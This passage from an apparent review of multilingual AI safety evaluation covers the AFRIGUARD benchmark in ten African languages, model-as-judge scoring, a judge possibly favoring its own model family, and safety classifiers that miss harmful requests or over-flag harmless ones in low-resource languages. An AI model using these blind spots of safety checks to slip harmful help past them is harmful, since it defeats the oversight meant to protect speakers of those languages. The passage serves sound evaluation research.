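More recent work has begun to include more African languages. For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) created safe and unsafe requests in ten of them, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and Zulu. Native speakers labeled the requests and checked the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then judged chatbots' replies on safety, cultural understanding and language quality, and people checked a sample of its verdicts.

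Their results show why a safety judge needs to assess the quality of the language. Some chatbots failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled, incomplete or beside the point. A judge that checks only whether a reply contains harmful help would count these as safe, and a weak chatbot would appear to have learned to refuse. With the more detailed instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 out of 100 for safety and 8.4 for quality of language in the African languages, compared with 76.0 and 74.1 in English.

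These scores do not measure the judge's language bias, because the replies were not translations of one another. Llama probably wrote much worse in the African languages, but a judge that reads Wolof poorly could also have misjudged some good replies. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell much less, from 98.8 to 96.7 for safety. Luna and the judge belong to the same model family, so the judge may have favored Luna's replies over Llama's.

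Azime and colleagues also tested models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. In the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other specialized safety models more often flagged harmless ones. The direction of the error therefore depended on the model, just as some judges are too lenient on code and others too strict. Mistakes in multilingual safety tests can also have causes other than a poor grasp of the language, since the judge that accepted harmful advice in response to a Telugu prompt was evaluating an answer in English.

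Evaluators can translate an answer into English before judging it, to get around a judge's weakness in the original language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares this method with judging the original answers directly, using Gemma 3 27B as the judge. The two sets of scores were close in languages with moderate or large amounts of training text, but differed somewhat in Zulu. Close agreement does not prove that either set is right. Translation can also repair an awkward answer or introduce a mistake, most likely in the low-resource languages where judges are weakest.
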